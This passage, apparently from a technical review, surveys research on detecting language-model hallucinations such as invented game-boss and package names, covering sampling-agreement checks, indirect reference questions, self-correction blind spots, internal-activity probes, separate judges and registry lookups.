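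Kalai and colleagues tested a two-answer safeguard, the smallest possible sampling check, and found that agreement between answers is still informative in more recent models.

Newer detectors often measure disagreement differently but keep the same basic assumption. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that the model has no stable belief. One module of *SelfCheck-Eval* measures how common each word of a response is across the samples, counting words with very similar meanings together. By itself, this module could miss a recombined name. If the samples mention Ashen Warden and Drowned Cantor, both words in "Drowned Warden" are common, even if no sample contains that name.

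A cut-off that works for one model may also fail for another. Yang and colleagues took a version of SelfCheckGPT that measures textual similarity, set its cut-off using GPT-3's passages and applied it to ChatGPT's articles. It flagged 76 of the 78 false articles, but only 26% of the articles it flagged were false, and it did no better than flagging every article would have.

### The reference test

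Once a model has produced a name, it can answer questions about the thing the name supposedly refers to. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023), Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues tested this with titles of computer science books and papers. Like bosses' names, many of the false titles combined parts of real ones.

The researchers asked each model for five references on each of 200 topics, then searched the web for the exact titles. They counted a title as fabricated if the search found nothing. Four experts each checked 100 of the labels for GPT-4 and agreed with at least 99. By this measure, 46.8% of GPT-4's titles and 59.6% of ChatGPT's were fabricated.

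They then compared two ways for the model to check a title. In the direct check, they asked the model ten times whether the reference existed and recorded the share of "yes" replies. In the indirect check, they asked it in three separate runs who wrote the reference, then had the same model estimate how much the author lists overlapped. If a reply contained no author list, perhaps because the model couldn't find the reference, they counted the overlap as zero.

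A model asked whether a made-up title exists may say "yes" every time, because many subjects do have a survey or an introductory textbook. Naming the authors requires more specific knowledge, and a model without it has many plausible names to choose from. In the researchers' illustration, a model confirmed that a survey of communication complexity existed, but named three authors in one run and two entirely different ones in another. The researchers compare this method to interviewing witnesses separately and asking open-ended questions.

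The indirect check was more accurate than direct questioning for ChatGPT and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. For GPT-4 they were about equal, with AUROCs of 0.878 for the indirect check and 0.887 for the best direct question. Combining them gave the best result for every model, which suggests they partly catch different errors. Neither worked well for the smallest Llama 2 model.

To apply the test to "Drowned Warden", we could ask in three separate new conversations which item the boss drops when defeated. Different answers, such as a bell, a lantern and a ring, would suggest that the model has no stored fact about such a boss. The question presupposes that the boss exists, which encourages the model to invent an answer, but invented answers are useful here as long as they vary.

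A model's answers won't vary between runs if the name itself suggests the answer. Asked where the boss Drowned Warden is found, a model might name a flooded prison every time. When asked about the false title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, GPT-4 named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors in all three runs, because they wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. A question about an arbitrary detail, such as the item the boss drops, should therefore work better than one about the boss's home or appearance.

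Arbitrary details are also the ones a model is least likely to know about a real boss. It may have stored the name "Drowned Cantor" but nothing about the item, so its answers would vary too. Agrawal and colleagues found the same kind of error with real papers whose authors the model could not recall.

The earlier list of 100 names had 70 real and 30 false. If the three answers agreed for half of the real names and a tenth of the false ones, keeping only the names with consistent answers would leave 35 real and 3 false. The false share would fall from 30% to about 8%, but half the real names would be lost. These agreement rates are invented, and for an obscure game the loss of real names could easily be larger.

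### Answering without seeing the draft

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* mentions chain-of-verification, a 2023 technique for having a model check its own facts. The model drafts a reply, writes questions that test the draft's claims, answers them and revises the draft. In the separated form, it answers the questions without seeing the draft.

Yang and colleagues saw the reason for this separation when they tried a related method, in which one copy of ChatGPT cross-examines another about an article. The second copy took its answers from the article instead of from memory, and the examiner approved everything. The researchers then hid the earlier conversation from the second copy and removed the words "regarding your claim" from the request. After these changes, the method flagged 16 articles, including 12 of the 78 false ones, so it still missed most of the errors. Because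 the researchers made both changes at once, we can't tell how much the separation alone contributed.

Their own method, reverse validation, gives the model an article's claims without the subject's name and prompts it to identify the subject. The article passes if the model returns the original name. The method caught 60 of the 78 false articles but also flagged 65 of the 222 accurate ones. Many of these false alarms came from strict matching, as when the model answered "Max Emanuel" instead of "Maximilian II Emanuel".

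For the game, reverse validation could mean asking the model to name the boss who sings in the sunken chapel. If it answered "Drowned Cantor", then "Drowned Warden" was probably a mistake. This check depends on the description being right. If the model had also invented the singing and the chapel, it might connect them with "Drowned Warden" again and appear to confirm the name.

Farquhar and colleagues combined separate questions with sampling to check GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. They split the text into 150 factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times, and the researchers calculated the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim. This ranked the claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each one was likely to be true.

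### When every sample repeats the error

All these comparisons rely on false answers varying between samples, but some false answers are the same every time. The tests on package names showed that a model can produce the same false name in ten runs out of ten. A sampling check can't distinguish that name from one the model remembers well. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that their method targets what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and excludes consistent errors learned from bad training data.

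Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model answers one question with the false name "Drowned Warden" 90% of the time and with another false name the other 10%. It answers a second question with the correct boss 70% of the time and with one wrong name the other 30%. The semantic entropy is 0.33 for the first question and 0.61 for the second. A thousand samples would measure both values more precisely, but the false answer would still appear more reliable than the true one.

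Outdated facts cause a similar failure. In one article, ChatGPT wrote that the National Hockey League had 31 teams, although a 32nd team had joined in 2021. Reverse validation missed the error because the model still identified the league from the old number.

A model can be confidently wrong even about something it has learned correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, then changed the text around the question. One version opened with a child asking for help with a school project. Another described two students taking a test and included deliberate spelling mistakes. The model then answered some of the questions incorrectly.

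Simhi and colleagues measured the model's certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. Models trained to follow instructions were more overconfident. For Mistral 7B, about 20% of the base version's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

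The two altered settings tended to produce these confident errors on the same questions, far more often than expected by chance. Of the three existing methods the researchers tried for abstaining under uncertainty, the one based on the diversity of sampled answers missed the most errors.

Simhi and colleagues' result shows that high certainty is an unreliable sign of truth even when the model has the right answer in memory. Their 10% to 40% range is not an estimate of how many fabricated names would pass a check, because they excluded questions the model couldn't answer and questions on which it firmly held a false belief. Most names invented through weak recall probably come from questions of those two kinds.

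### The same error in the user's message

A model may also fail to correct an error simply because the error is in its own reply. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by inserting a wrong answer into a model's reply and letting the model continue. In a matching test, the same wrong answer appeared in the user's message. Accuracy is how often the model went on to reach the correct answer, and the "blind spot" is the proportion of that accuracy lost when the error is in its own reply:

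blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with error in own reply / accuracy with error in user's message)

On school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 65.2% of the errors in the user's message but only 1.9% of those in its own reply, a relative drop, or "blind spot", of 97%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open non-reasoning models on the three main tests.

Two of those three tests cover mathematics, and the third consists of trivial questions about sums, letters and which of two numbers is larger, so none of them concerns factual recall. Tsui found a similar blind spot in logic and object-tracking puzzles. The only factual test used errors that two models had made and left uncorrected, so their accuracy in their own replies is zero by definition. The first three rows of the table are averages over all 14 models.

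| Errors tested | Accuracy, own reply | Accuracy, user's message |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted: sums, letters, comparing numbers | 50% | 91% |
| Inserted: school mathematics | 18% | 88% |
| From model-written solutions: harder mathematics | 20% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B's own: mathematics (138) | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B's own: facts (130) | 0% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 7B's own: facts (76) | 0% | 5% |

Moving factual errors into the user's message helped Llama correct about 14 of 130 and Qwen about 4 of 76. The models evidently had the knowledge to fix those errors. The remaining failures are ambiguous, because a model may lack the knowledge or fail to use it. Accuracy is also a demanding measure here, since a model that rejected "Drowned Warden" but couldn't supply "Drowned Cantor" would still be counted as wrong.

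The larger contrast in the table is between errors chosen by someone else and errors the model made itself, which fits the earlier evidence that models have more trouble rejecting their own mistakes. The table does not show that models easily correct mathematics but not facts, because Llama fixed an even smaller share of its own mathematical errors.

Tsui traces the blind spot to post-training. The typical example in the ordinary training sets Tsui examined contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however", while examples written by reasoning models often contain dozens. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot on the three main tests. Adding "Wait" after an inserted error reduced the other models' blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training.

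That remedy may be much less useful for names. In the three main tests, a model that stops to reconsider can work out the answer again from the question. Adding "Wait" after "Drowned Warden" might prompt the model to recall Drowned Cantor, or it might prompt the model to invent another boss. Putting the name in the user's message is also risky, because several models in the film and novel experiment accepted their own false claims when a user repeated them.

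## What the network's internal activity reveals about a false name

A model may give the same false name, "Drowned Warden", every time and then confirm it when asked. Its output doesn't reveal the error, but its internal activity might still differ from the activity that produces a real name. Researchers with access to the weights can look for such a difference by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts from this activity whether an answer is false.

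### How a probe works

The simplest probe multiplies each number in a token's representation h by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a representation had only two numbers, 2 and −1. With weights of 0.5 and −1.5 and a constant of −1, the total would be 1.5, which corresponds to an 82% probability of an error. Real representations have thousands of numbers. Researchers find the weights and the constant by running the network on many answers labelled true or false and adjusting them until the probe's predictions fit the labels. They then test the probe on new answers.

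If the probe succeeds, the network's activity contains a sign of error that a weighted sum can extract. The network may not use that sign when it answers, just as some recognition features track known names without controlling whether the network declines to answer.

The early study *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (Duan, Yang and Tam, 2024) gave LLaMA 2 models the same question, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. The correct answer changed the network's final representation more than the false one did. But the researchers supplied both answers, and a model's own errors can be harder to detect than those chosen by someone else.

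### Flagging names as the model writes them

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on text that the models had written themselves. They prompted the models to write about specialised topics, famous people, research literature and landmark court cases, and to include as many names, dates and other details as possible. They mainly tested Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and ran smaller experiments on Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models.

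Claude 4 Sonnet labeled the results by picking out each name, date, citation or similar detail and searching the web for it. It marked each one as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information, and the researchers counted the last two as hallucinated. The probe scores each token as the model writes, and a name's score is the highest among its tokens, so one high-scoring token in "Drowned Warden" would be enough to flag the whole name.

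The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. "Entropy" is the model's uncertainty about the next token. To measure semantic entropy in long texts, the researchers sampled ten continuations starting just before each name.

| Test | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual texts | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical texts | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
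| Trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The last column shows results with adapters, which are small trainable components added to the network. Adapters improve detection but also change the activity that the probe reads, so the simple probe is better evidence of what the original network contained. The simple probe did not always outperform entropy, which scored slightly higher on trivia for the 8-billion-parameter model (0.94 against 0.92). The trivia test was also easier than ordinary use, because it included only questions that a model had answered correctly in all five attempts or wrongly in all five.

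Obeso and colleagues also asked the two Llama models whether sentences they had just written contained a hallucination. The models' verdicts had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long texts, and training the models to give better verdicts helped little. These scores are for sentences and the table's are for individual names, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, the gap between them on long texts is large enough to suggest that the network's activity contains signs of error that its verdicts don't reflect.

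A probe with an AUROC of 0.87 still misses many false names. On the long factual texts, the simple probe caught 64.5% of hallucinated details while wrongly flagging 10% of supported ones. At those rates, removing every flagged name from the earlier list of 70 real and 30 false names would leave 63 real names and about 11 false ones, so 14% of the remaining names would be false.

The drawback is greater when a model uses the probe to decide whether to answer at all. Obeso and colleagues stopped Llama 3.3 70B whenever the probe's score for a token passed 0.5 and replaced the answer with an abstention. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, wrong answers fell from about 55% of all questions to 9%, but correct answers also fell, from 21% to 10%.

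### What the labels contribute

Obeso and colleagues' probes run without web search, but they were trained using what Claude found online about thousands of other names. Their weights summarise how the network's activity relates to those findings. A model judging its own answers lacks this information, so the probes are not self-checks in the strict sense.

If neither the probe's labels nor the model's training data mention a game's boss, the probe will give the name "Drowned Warden" the same score whether or not it is real. At most, the score can indicate that the network's activity is of a kind that usually accompanies a false name.

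Errors in the labels also pass into the probe. A person who checked 50 labels by searching the web agreed with 84% of them. In another check, the researchers planted 904 errors in passages adapted from Wikipedia. Claude caught 80.6% of the errors but flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

Obscure names are a particular problem because the researchers counted the label "insufficient information" as hallucinated. If a search found nothing about a forgotten game, Claude could give that label to both the real Drowned Cantor and the invented Drowned Warden. A probe trained on enough such cases would learn to flag obscure names as well as invented ones.

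### False answers with a strong association

Cheang and colleagues argue that internal activity mainly shows whether a model is recalling something, and only indirectly whether the answer is true. In one of their examples, a model says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The training data often mention Obama and Chicago together, so the model can reach the false answer by the same process it uses to recall a true one.

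To test this, they gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". After the model answered, they blocked attention from later tokens to the subject's name and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original probabilities p and the new ones q:

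JS = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

The measure of the subject's influence is zero if blocking the subject changes nothing. For each model, Cheang and colleagues used the average for its correct answers as the threshold. A false answer above the threshold is an associated hallucination, driven by a strong learned link between the subject and the answer. Any other false answer is an unassociated hallucination, which the model produces while relying little on anything it has stored about the subject.

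This test detects whether the model relies on the game's title, but not whether the association it learned is correct. In the earlier example of choosing a word after "Drowned", strong recall means that the title adds 3 to the score of "Cantor". Blocking the title removes that boost, so the probability of "Cantor" falls from 91% to 33% and the divergence is 0.19. With weak recall, the probability falls only from 38% to 33%, and the divergence is about 0.001. If the model had learned the wrong link and the title added 3 to "Warden" instead, the divergence would again be 0.19.

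LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so associated hallucinations made up 16% of its false answers. To count as associated, a false answer had to depend on the subject more than the average correct answer did, so some answers classed as unassociated may still have drawn on a weaker association.

Associated hallucinations looked much like correct answers inside the network. By layer 25, the representations at the end of the prompt differed widely within both groups, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 (1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction). Unassociated hallucinations stayed closer together, at about 0.5, probably because the shared wording of the prompts influenced them more than the individual subjects did. The researchers had used attention flow to sort the answers, so it was bound to differ, but disrupting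 either the subject's representation or the final token's gave the same pattern.

They then trained detectors to separate correct answers from one kind of hallucination at a time. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA:

| Information used | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's representation | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Representation at the end of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
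| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Subject's popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The answer's probability and the subject's popularity were no better than guessing at detecting associated hallucinations. The best probe did better, but would still rank a false answer as less suspect than a true one about 31% of the time. Mistral showed the same contrast. Sampling five answers and measuring their agreement also had limited success, with an AUROC of 0.62 for LLaMA's associated hallucinations, compared with 0.84 for its unassociated ones.

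Associated hallucinations, which are hard to detect, were more common for popular subjects. Among the least popular people, as measured by Wikipedia page views, 1% of LLaMA's answers were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated. Among the most popular, the figures were 14% and 34%. False answers were therefore less common overall for popular people, but the share of them that were associated hallucinations rose from about 1% to 29%.

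The same overlap limited attempts to teach the model to refuse. Cheang and colleagues trained one copy of LLaMA to refuse on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations and another to refuse on 1,000 associated ones. They also trained both copies to give 1,000 correct answers. On new questions, the first copy refused in 82% of unassociated cases, while the second refused in only 33% of associated cases.

The copy that produced the 82% figure, which was trained on unassociated hallucinations, also refused 29.5% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly and 28% of those that had produced associated hallucinations. So it was no more likely to refuse a question that led to an associated hallucination than one the original model could answer.

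### Truth or recall?

Obeso and colleagues' high scores are compatible with this blind spot, because they didn't separate false names by how the model had produced them. Suppose a probe had an AUROC of 0.69 for associated errors and 0.93 for unassociated ones, in the proportions found for LLaMA. Its overall AUROC would be the weighted average:

0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93 ≈ 0.89

That is close to the scores for long factual texts, even though the probe would detect one in six errors poorly. The calculation shows that an average of 0.89 can't rule out this weakness in Obeso and colleagues' probes. It doesn't prove that they have it, because the models and texts were different.

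The studies also read the network at different points. Cheang and colleagues' probes read activity only up to the end of the prompt, before the answer appeared, while Obeso and colleagues' probes read it at the tokens of the name. Models can sometimes recognise a fact that they can't produce, so activity at the name may contain extra evidence, and Cheang and colleagues may have underestimated how well a probe at the name would detect associated errors.

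A probe also doesn't need access to the generator's recall process. Obeso and colleagues passed text written by one model through another model's network and read the activity there. Detection scores were usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the second model's own text. The probes must therefore be detecting something in how the second network processes the finished text, perhaps including whether it recognises the name.

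The clearest support for Cheang and colleagues comes from an experiment in which Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) controlled how strongly surnames predicted attributes such as birthplace. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, they trained small models on biographies of invented people, where the surname determined the attribute with probability ρ and the attribute was otherwise random. As ρ rose, probes and confidence measures became worse at detecting hallucinations, and most performed poorly at 0.9. Refusal training also worked less well, and increasing the models' size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters didn't fix the problem.

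Wang and colleagues found a similar trend in GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B on SimpleQA. They estimated how strong an association was from how often the question's subject and the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. For the most strongly linked pairs, most detectors were barely better than chance. Co-occurrence is only a rough proxy for what a model has learned, but this finding and the controlled experiment together make Cheang and colleagues' explanation more convincing.

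The surname experiment also suggests that a model can form a strong association without knowing about the particular subject. It might guess a Russian birthplace for an unfamiliar person from the surname alone. Some of Cheang and colleagues' associated hallucinations could have arisen this way, since a person's name gives clues to their parents' names. The title of an unknown game could likewise lead a model to give a false boss name confidently, so a probe may miss the error even when the subject is obscure.

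Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* that probes don't always rely on the same evidence. Across 12 models, they blocked information from the key words of the question and checked whether the probe's verdict on the answer changed. The verdicts that changed were mostly about popular subjects and questions the model answered well. Verdicts on obscure subjects more often stayed the same, and the ones that did barely changed even when the researchers removed the whole question.

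For an obscure game, a probe might therefore classify "Drowned Warden" as true or false based largely on the answer itself. That could help if the name is unfamiliar to the network, but it wouldn't show whether a real name comes from this game or another one.

Luo and colleagues also replaced the subject of a question that the model had answered correctly, so that the answer no longer fitted. The probe often changed its prediction for verdicts that depended on the question, which shows that a probe can respond to a mismatch between question and answer. But a randomly chosen new subject would rarely have a strong link to the old answer, so most of the mismatches would resemble unassociated errors. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the probe tracks truth or only recall when a wrong answer is strongly linked to the subject.

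Other results suggest that networks represent something more general than recall. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements judged answers to a broad academic test better than probes trained on that test. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the others, but did poorly on lies meant to please the user and on prompts that set up an expectation of false statements. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that the separation between true and false statements depends on the statements' superficial resemblance to training text.

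On balance, the evidence suggests that probes respond to a mix of recall, familiarity and perhaps some more general sign of truth. None of these studies shows a probe reliably separating a strongly associated falsehood from a fact. This limit matters if developers use probes in training, as in *Features as Rewards* (2026), because a model can learn only from the errors that its probe detects.

### A false boss in a famous game

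Neither Cheang and colleagues nor Obeso and colleagues tested game characters, so applying their results to a boss's name is an inference. If the made-up game were famous, "Drowned Warden" could well be an associated hallucination, because the title would be familiar and both words would be linked to the game through Drowned Cantor and Ashen Warden. A probe might then find activity much like that behind a correct answer. The familiar title might also have made the model less likely to abstain, and so more likely to give the kind of false name that is hardest to detect.

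Even among the most popular people in Cheang and colleagues' test, about 71% of LLaMA's false answers were unassociated. Similarly, a model could know a famous game's setting and still invent a name for the boss of an optional dungeon from the general style of fantasy names. If it would also answer "Shadow King" for a dozen other games, the game's title would have contributed little to the answer, and a probe would have a better chance of detecting that the name is false.

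A single name could combine recall and guessing. The model might recall "Drowned" because of the title, then add "Warden" because that word is common in similar games. The token for "Drowned" would look like ordinary recall, while the one for "Warden" might show signs of a guess. Obeso and colleagues' rule of taking the highest score in a name would suit this case, but a probe that read only the end of the prompt would miss any signal at the second word.

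Researchers could test these possibilities by asking an open model to name bosses from both famous and lesser-known games, then checking the names against the games' files to identify the false ones. They could then block attention to the game's title at each word to see which parts of a name depended on it. They could also compare the probe's scores for false names that depended on the title with its scores for real names.

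## What a separate judge can do that the generator cannot

The researchers need the game's files for any such comparison, because they must first establish which names are false. A separate judge is a checker other than the generator, such as a program that searches the files for "Drowned Warden". A person or another language model can also be a separate judge, with or without access to the files.

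A separate judge can have three advantages over a self-check. It may have access to an outside record. If it is another model, it may make different errors. It also didn't write the answer, so it isn't continuing a text that already contains the false name. Few judges have all three advantages. A second model without the game's files has only the last two, and the original model in a new conversation has only the last.

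Access to a record helps whoever has it. A self-check can't carry more information about the game's bosses than the weights do, but a judge that consults a record R has a higher limit:

I(T; V) ≤ I(T; W, R)

A complete list of the bosses settles which names are real, whether a judge reads it or the generator reads it before answering. If someone pastes the three names into the question, the original model should name a real boss without any judge.

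A judge still has an advantage when the record is large. PyPI lists far too many packages to fit in an ordinary prompt, so a generator needs a search system to select the entries likely to be useful before it writes. The judge already has the name and only has to look it up.

### Judges with and without the right answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a correct reference answer helps a model judge other models' work. Six models answered 200 questions, 160 on business and finance and 40 on mathematics and reasoning. Three analysts marked each answer, and the researchers dropped the 13% of cases without a clear verdict. Five of the models then judged the rest with no reference, with a reference the judge had written, or with one written by a person.

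The table covers only questions the judge itself had answered wrongly. The scores are Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when a judge agrees with the analysts only as often as chance would predict and 1 when it always agrees.

| Judge | No reference | Its own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
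| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

When GPT-4o judged answers to questions it had answered correctly itself, a human-written reference raised its score only from 0.46 to 0.59. The reference therefore helped most when the judge didn't know the answer. Whether the reference was correct mattered more than whether a human wrote it, since GPT-4o's answers worked nearly as well once people had checked and approved them.

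These questions mostly call for calculation or reasoning, so a judge has some chance of working out the answer, but it can't work out a boss's name that way. A judge that knows nothing about the game and has no record should do no better than the judges in the "No reference" column.

In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models for a biography of Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, and marked the errors himself, since he was the best authority on his own life. Many of the errors were fabricated names. Several models placed him in nonexistent research groups with neat acronyms, such as a "Software Technology research group" called SOFT. Grok 3 credited him with a tool called AstOrGen, although the one he wrote is called Astor.

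He then tested whether five models could take over the marking. He gave them a list of the false statements he had found across all the answers, but not his biography, and they had to pick out the ones that appeared in each text. Precision is the share of a judge's flags that were correct, recall is the share of the errors it found, and F1 combines the two.

| Judge | Errors in its own biography of Monperrus | Precision | Recall | F1 |
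|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 25% | 34% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | 61% | 57% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 65% | 88% | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 72% | 92% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 99% | 88% | 0.93 |

Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge, was the only one of the five that had made errors about Monperrus. With the list in its prompt, it only had to match statements accurately, not recall facts about his life. This result covers only one subject, though. A model can also avoid errors by writing very little, so a zero in the table doesn't prove that the model had learned the facts.

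Monperrus points out that a list of known falsehoods can't expose a new one. If the game's fans kept a list of false bosses that included "Drowned Warden" but not "Pale Cantor", a judge using it would accept "Pale Cantor". A list of the three real bosses would rule out both.

### Different errors and a fresh reading

The evidence that a second model helps by making different errors is weaker. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a coding assistant in which Llama 3.1 8B writes Python code and a detector checks the package names. If the smaller model fails twice, the larger Llama 3.3 70B takes over. The larger model also failed on 71 of the 85 prompts that reached it (83.5%), often with the same false names.

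Raj and Sahu attribute this to the two Llama models' shared training and recommend a fallback from another family, but they haven't tested one. About a third of their prompts were meant to provoke inventions, and any model might fail on those. The larger model also wrote new code instead of judging the first model's, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about judging.

Models from different companies share some errors. Five of them invented the same 104 package names, and two models accepted the same false sports scores more often than they would if their errors were independent. A second model may catch names that only the first one invents, but its approval is weak evidence that a name is real.

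The benefit of a fresh reading is clearest in Tsui's experiment, where models corrected far more errors in a user's message than in their own replies. But the improvement was small for factual errors. A model can also get this benefit by reviewing its own answer in a new conversation, so a second model isn't necessary.

Krumdick and colleagues found that model judges wrongly accepted incorrect answers more often when the answers were their own. They call this self-preference, but part of it may arise because a judge's own wrong answers all come from questions it got wrong, and without a correct reference it judges any answer to those questions poorly. A human-written reference reduced both these errors and the gap in error rates between a judge's own answers and other models'.

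### Looking up a package

A program with a good record needs no opinion about which names sound right. Churilov checked the 2026 models' package names against the live registries as follows:

1. Extract names from the install commands and import statements in the model's output.
2. Discard anything that can't be a package name, such as file paths, modules built into the language, and strings that the registry's rules forbid.
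3. Query the registry about each remaining name by two methods. PyPI has two suitable interfaces. For npm, the methods are the registry's own record and a service called deps.dev.
4. Record "exists" if the query finds the package, "absent" if it returns the standard "not found" error, and "unknown" for anything else, such as a timeout.
5. Repeat both queries at least 12 hours later. A name is absent only if both methods fail to find it in both rounds. If the methods disagree, it is unknown.
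6. If the package exists, compare its creation date with the time when the model produced the name.

Repeating the query guards against temporary faults. If a query wrongly returned "not found" for 1% of real packages, and the errors were independent, all four queries would fail once in 100 million cases. The errors aren't fully independent, because two methods can read the same faulty entry. The 14,821 requests on November 7 and 8, 2026 produced no server errors. Names were marked unknown for other reasons, such as a removed package having no creation date.

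The models had produced their answers in April, so the last step matters. These are the final verdicts on the distinct names that reached the live check:

| Verdict | PyPI | npm |
|---|---|---|
| False, and still absent in November | 1,724 | 533 |
| False in April, but registered since | 22 | 3 |
| Real, because the package already existed | 84 | 77 |
| Unknown | 21 | 0 |

A check in November that ignored dates would have accepted the 25 names registered since April. At least one of those packages contained malware.

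### False accusations

Earlier versions of the study used static lists of packages from 2025. The lists were older than the models' answers, so these versions counted packages published in between as fabricated. They also confused packages with modules. For example, a Python programmer installs the package opencv-python but writes "import cv2" to use it. That line is correct even if no package is called cv2.

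For Claude Haiku 4.5, Churilov withdrew 296 of 1,394 supposed fabrications. Of these, 189 were module names of real packages and 51 were packages that already existed when the model named them. Most of the others were strings that no registry would accept. The measured fabrication rate fell by about a fifth for every model, and the list of names that all five models invented shrank from the 127 first reported.

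The corrected study does not flag a name as possibly fabricated if it appears only in import statements and a published table links it to a real package. It still flags a name that also appears in an install command, because the command would fetch whatever has that exact name. The table covers only about 1,157 common modules, so some flags may still be wrong.

Raj and Sahu have a similar table, but their detector checks it only when PyPI has no package by that name. They limit it this way because an attacker could register a malicious package under a module's name, and the table would otherwise lead the detector to accept it. A second check looks for warning signs in existing packages, such as no listed maintainer.

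About half of the detector's flags (90 of 179) were for names that exist on PyPI. Raj and Sahu treat these as lookalikes that a simple lookup would miss. But 36 of the 90 were for "pil", and PIL is the correct module name for the package Pillow. Some of these flags are therefore probably false, and dangerous lookalikes may make up well under half of the total.

### Looking up "Drowned Warden"

The same procedure works for the game. The judge first needs a specific claim to test, in this case that a boss called Drowned Warden appears in the released English version. It then searches the text that players see, allowing for variants such as "The Drowned Warden".

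The second method is to search the data that defines the game's enemies. This data may use labels such as "boss_02" instead of the displayed names, so the judge has to match each label to its name. Otherwise it could reject Drowned Cantor for the same reason that the early package study rejected correct module names.

| Name | Text shown to players | Enemy data | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashen Warden | Found | Found | Exists |
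| Drowned Warden | Not found | Not found | Absent |
| Drowned Warden, if the data is encrypted | Not found | Unreadable | Unknown |

Neither search found "Drowned Warden", so the model's answer is a fabrication. If a line of dialogue mentioned "a drowned warden" but the enemy data had no such boss, a person should read the line. Even if the studio later added the boss, the answer was false when the model gave it.

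### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A guide to the game contains many claims, not just one name. *FActScore* (2023) introduced a way to score such texts by splitting them into short statements, each with a single piece of information, and checking every statement against a chosen source:

score = statements the source supports / all statements

Suppose a guide makes five statements: the game is a dark fantasy, it has three bosses, and Ashen Warden, Drowned Warden and Pale Huntress are among them. Four of the statements are true, so the guide scores 80% even though one boss is fabricated. *OpenFActScore* (2025) notes that the method assumes every statement has equal weight and the source doesn't contradict itself. The score also ignores omissions, so a model can raise it by writing less.

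SAFE, from 2024, replaced the fixed source with web search. A language model splits the text into facts, searches for each one and decides whether the results support it. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), a later system, FaStFact, saves time by using the model's confidence to skip some searches. That could bring back the weakness of self-checks, because the system might never look up a false name that has high confidence. *EAVer* (2026) trains one model to group the claims, search, reuse what it has found and give the verdicts.

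Comparisons between automated checkers and people give very different results. In *NewsBench* (2026), an AI judge's verdicts on claims in news answers had an average F1 of 0.69 against experts' final labels. But the experts agreed only moderately with each other, at 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts had called true, and found that in 60% of them the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous.

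*CAAFC* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.946 between its models and the majority of three human annotators. That figure covers only verdicts on which the models were unanimous, which probably leaves out the harder claims. The annotators also judged each claim from evidence they were given instead of searching for it themselves.

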